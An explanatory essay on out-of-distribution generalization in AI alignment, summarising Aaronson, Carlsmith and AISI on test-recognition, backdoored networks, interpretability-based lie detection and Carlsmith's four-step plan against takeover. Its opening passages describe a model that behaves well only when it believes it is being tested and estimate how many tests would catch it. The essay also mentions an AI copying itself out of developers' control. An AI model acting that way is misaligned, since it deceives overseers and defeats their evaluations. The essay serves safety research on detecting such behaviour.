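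A more cautious model would act only when it was nearly certain that nobody was testing it. If it mistakes one test in 10,000 for real use, 300 tests would expose it about 3 percent of the time, and developers would need roughly 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of catching it. Its caution would also make it pass up most of its real opportunities to act. These figures hold only if the tests are independent. If every test shares a telltale flaw, such as an implausible company name, 30,000 tests are little more likely to expose the model than one.

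A single accuracy score for recognizing tests is therefore not enough to judge the premise. Developers need to know how often a model mistakes a test for real use, whether those errors occur across many kinds of test, and whether the model behaves differently when it makes them.

The OOD argument also holds if a model can't recognize tests. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun weren't hiding anything from their developers. Carlsmith suggests that, similarly, a sincerely cooperative advanced AI may change once it has real power, or may reflect on its values in some new way and reach strange conclusions. The argument requires the model to recognize tests only in the case where the model is deceiving its testers.

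### Reasons for expecting the problem to be hard

None of Aaronson's lists calls OOD generalization harder than other problems. The reasons for pessimism come mainly from the theory itself.

Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation show that no method can guarantee success without assuming some relationship between the training and test distributions. Developers can't easily check whether sufficient assumptions hold, because they would need correct labels from deployment or a list of the features the true rule uses. If they had this information, they would already have solved much of the problem.

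Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how much an input differs from the training data. The yellow pixel produces the largest possible total variation distance, while a sentence revealing that nobody keeps records would add little to a count of changed words. As with agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations, a useful measure has to reflect which changes matter, and developers don't know that in advance. Without such a measure, the claim that a model is reliable on inputs close to its training data is too vague to prove or test.

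Even a successful theorem of the usual kind would still allow some failures. AISI notes that some proposed methods for supervising AI would ensure honesty in all but a share ε of cases. If ε is 0.001, a system that makes a million decisions may be dishonest in a thousand of them. That is tolerable if the errors are minor, but not if one of them lets a model copy itself out of its developers' control. AISI asks whether methods that continually correct a model could be applied to the actions it is considering, before it takes them.

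Theorists also don't fully understand ordinary training. AISI lists several things that remain unexplained, including the role of random noise from training on small batches and why some learning rates work better than others. A theorem about a simplified training process might not apply to a real one, and nobody yet knows which of these details are safe to ignore.

Most progress on alignment has come from trying things out, and Aaronson says the fear is that methods that only work empirically "will stop working when it counts", against a superintelligence. This is also an out-of-distribution problem, because researchers test alignment methods on the models they have but need them to work on models unlike those.

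### Generalization in practice

Models already generalize very well, which is the obvious objection to calling the problem central and hard. Aaronson and his co-authors agree that they do, and their theory is meant to explain why. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson described GPT-3 confidently answering that a two-legged cheetah would beat a four-legged zebra in a race. He called it extremely risky to base a case against AI on such failures, because the next version of a model often correctly answered questions that the previous one got wrong. It would be equally risky to base a case for danger on strange inputs that confuse current models.

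But this success is mostly on questions whose answers people can check. When a model is wrong about a cheetah, someone notices, and the developers can fix the next version. Developers get no such feedback on what a model would do with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Skills can also carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not, as happened in CoinRun.

Even the broad range of data that developers now train models on leaves some situations out of distribution, contrary to a related objection that it covers nearly everything. Breadth helps with situations that are rare in the training data, but Carlsmith describes several kinds that don't appear there. Some depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as a cure for cancer. For others, developers can get a few examples but not enough to train on, because each task takes months or requires very expensive equipment.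 Developers must also leave out situations in which a failure would be catastrophic, however much they can spend on data.

This last category grows as models improve. A chatbot with ordinary social skills is safe to test on volunteers, but a system that could manipulate almost anyone would be dangerous to talk to. One with exceptional hacking abilities might be unsafe to run on most computer systems. Developers therefore have fewer safe inputs on which to train and test more capable models, so they may not be able to broaden the data fast enough.

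### Looking inside the model

If developers could see which features a model uses, they wouldn't have to infer its rule from its behavior. Aaronson compared ignoring the option of looking inside the model to working with our hands tied, since developers have complete access to a network's weights and can record what every neuron does.

Aaronson found promise in an experiment by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt. When a prompt contains a series of false answers, such as "Does 2+2=4? No", a language model tends to continue the pattern and answer the next question falsely too. The researchers found that the model's inner layers still represented the true answer, which later layers overrode. Aaronson noted that no known principle explains why the method should work, and that it may find what the training text presents as true rather than what is true.

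The method has its own OOD problem. Researchers can check a lie detector only on lies they know about, mostly ones they induced themselves, but they need it to work on lies a model tells without being induced to. Those lies may be represented differently inside the network.

In the worst case, even someone who has all of a network's weights may be unable to find a grue-like rule in it. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in certain networks, so that the network behaves normally except on a secret input. As Aaronson explained to Filan, finding the backdoor is as hard as the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a large group of mutually connected points in an otherwise random graph. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves that problem. The proof covered only networks of depth two, and Aaronson later said that other researchers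 had found technical issues in the paper. The result also concerns backdoors that someone hides on purpose. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so the result doesn't show that a rule learned in training would be equally hard to find.

A certificate that covers every input is a more hopeful possibility, because it would hold whatever distribution the inputs came from. Paul Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture concerns a toy version of this. In it, a network reads 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and an input is bad if all n numbers are negative. If a random network's outputs behave like independent coin flips, each of the 2^(2n) inputs is bad with probability 2^(−n), so about 2^n of them should be bad. For n = 20, that is about a million inputs out of a trillion.

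A network with no bad inputs would therefore be a remarkable coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that every such network has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly and that distinguishes it from a random network with high confidence. Aaronson is skeptical, because a network might have no bad inputs for a reason nobody could understand. With John Dunbar, he has worked out for which random networks the question is worth asking. In some, the output hardly depends on the input, so the coin-flip picture fails. For a real model, someone would also have to define a bad output, which is difficult because good behavior is hard to formalize.

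Carlsmith expects interpretability to be useful but doubts it will soon be thorough enough to assure developers that they have missed nothing important. Very capable systems might also use concepts people can't follow, or compute functions that have no shorter explanation. He is more hopeful about using AI systems to do interpretability research, since its results are comparatively easy to check.

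### A narrower target

Developers may not need a general theory of OOD generalization. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance of succeeding at something like a takeover, and safe otherwise. Developers train and test an AI on safe inputs, and it only has to generalize to the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, which are far fewer than all possible ones. It can make many kinds of mistake there, as long as it doesn't take the catastrophic option. Carlsmith calls the challenge "generalization without room for mistakes" because developers can't try again after a disaster.

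People do sometimes manage this without a theorem. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon on their first attempt.

He divides the task into four steps:

1. Make the AI follow instructions on safe inputs, and judge accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this behavior.
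3. Make sure that nothing else about dangerous inputs stops it from following instructions.
4. Give it instructions that rule out catastrophic behavior.

Researchers can use this division to study the change to dangerous inputs separately from deception. Suppose an AI can press a button for extra computing power, which would help with almost any task, and its developers train it not to. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. To predict how it will behave with them, the developers can leave fans of several other teams out of training and then test the AI with those fans. If the AI isn't deceiving anyone and never presses the button in these tests, Carlsmith sees no special reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

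If an AI passes 30 held-out tests like these, and the next change of situation is a random draw from the same pool, developers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. This estimate relies on the same assumption as classical learning theory, applied to changes of situation instead of single inputs. Dolphins fans plausibly belong to the same pool as fans of other teams, but a first real opportunity to seize power may not belong to any pool that developers can sample safely, a limit that Carlsmith accepts.

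To make the step smaller, he suggests that developers avoid increasing an AI's abilities at the same time as they first expose it to dangerous inputs, because new abilities may change its psychology in unpredictable ways. He also thinks they only need to show that the present system refuses to start unlimited self-improvement without permission, not that its good behavior would survive the process. Each generation of AI can help make the next one safe.

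Carlsmith considers ruling out faked good behavior the hardest of the four steps. Developers would have to distinguish an AI that learned "be helpful" from one that learned "be helpful while observed", so narrowing the target doesn't remove the original problem. Even after that step, he isn't sure there is a principled way to anticipate everything that might go wrong when an AI first gets dangerous options.
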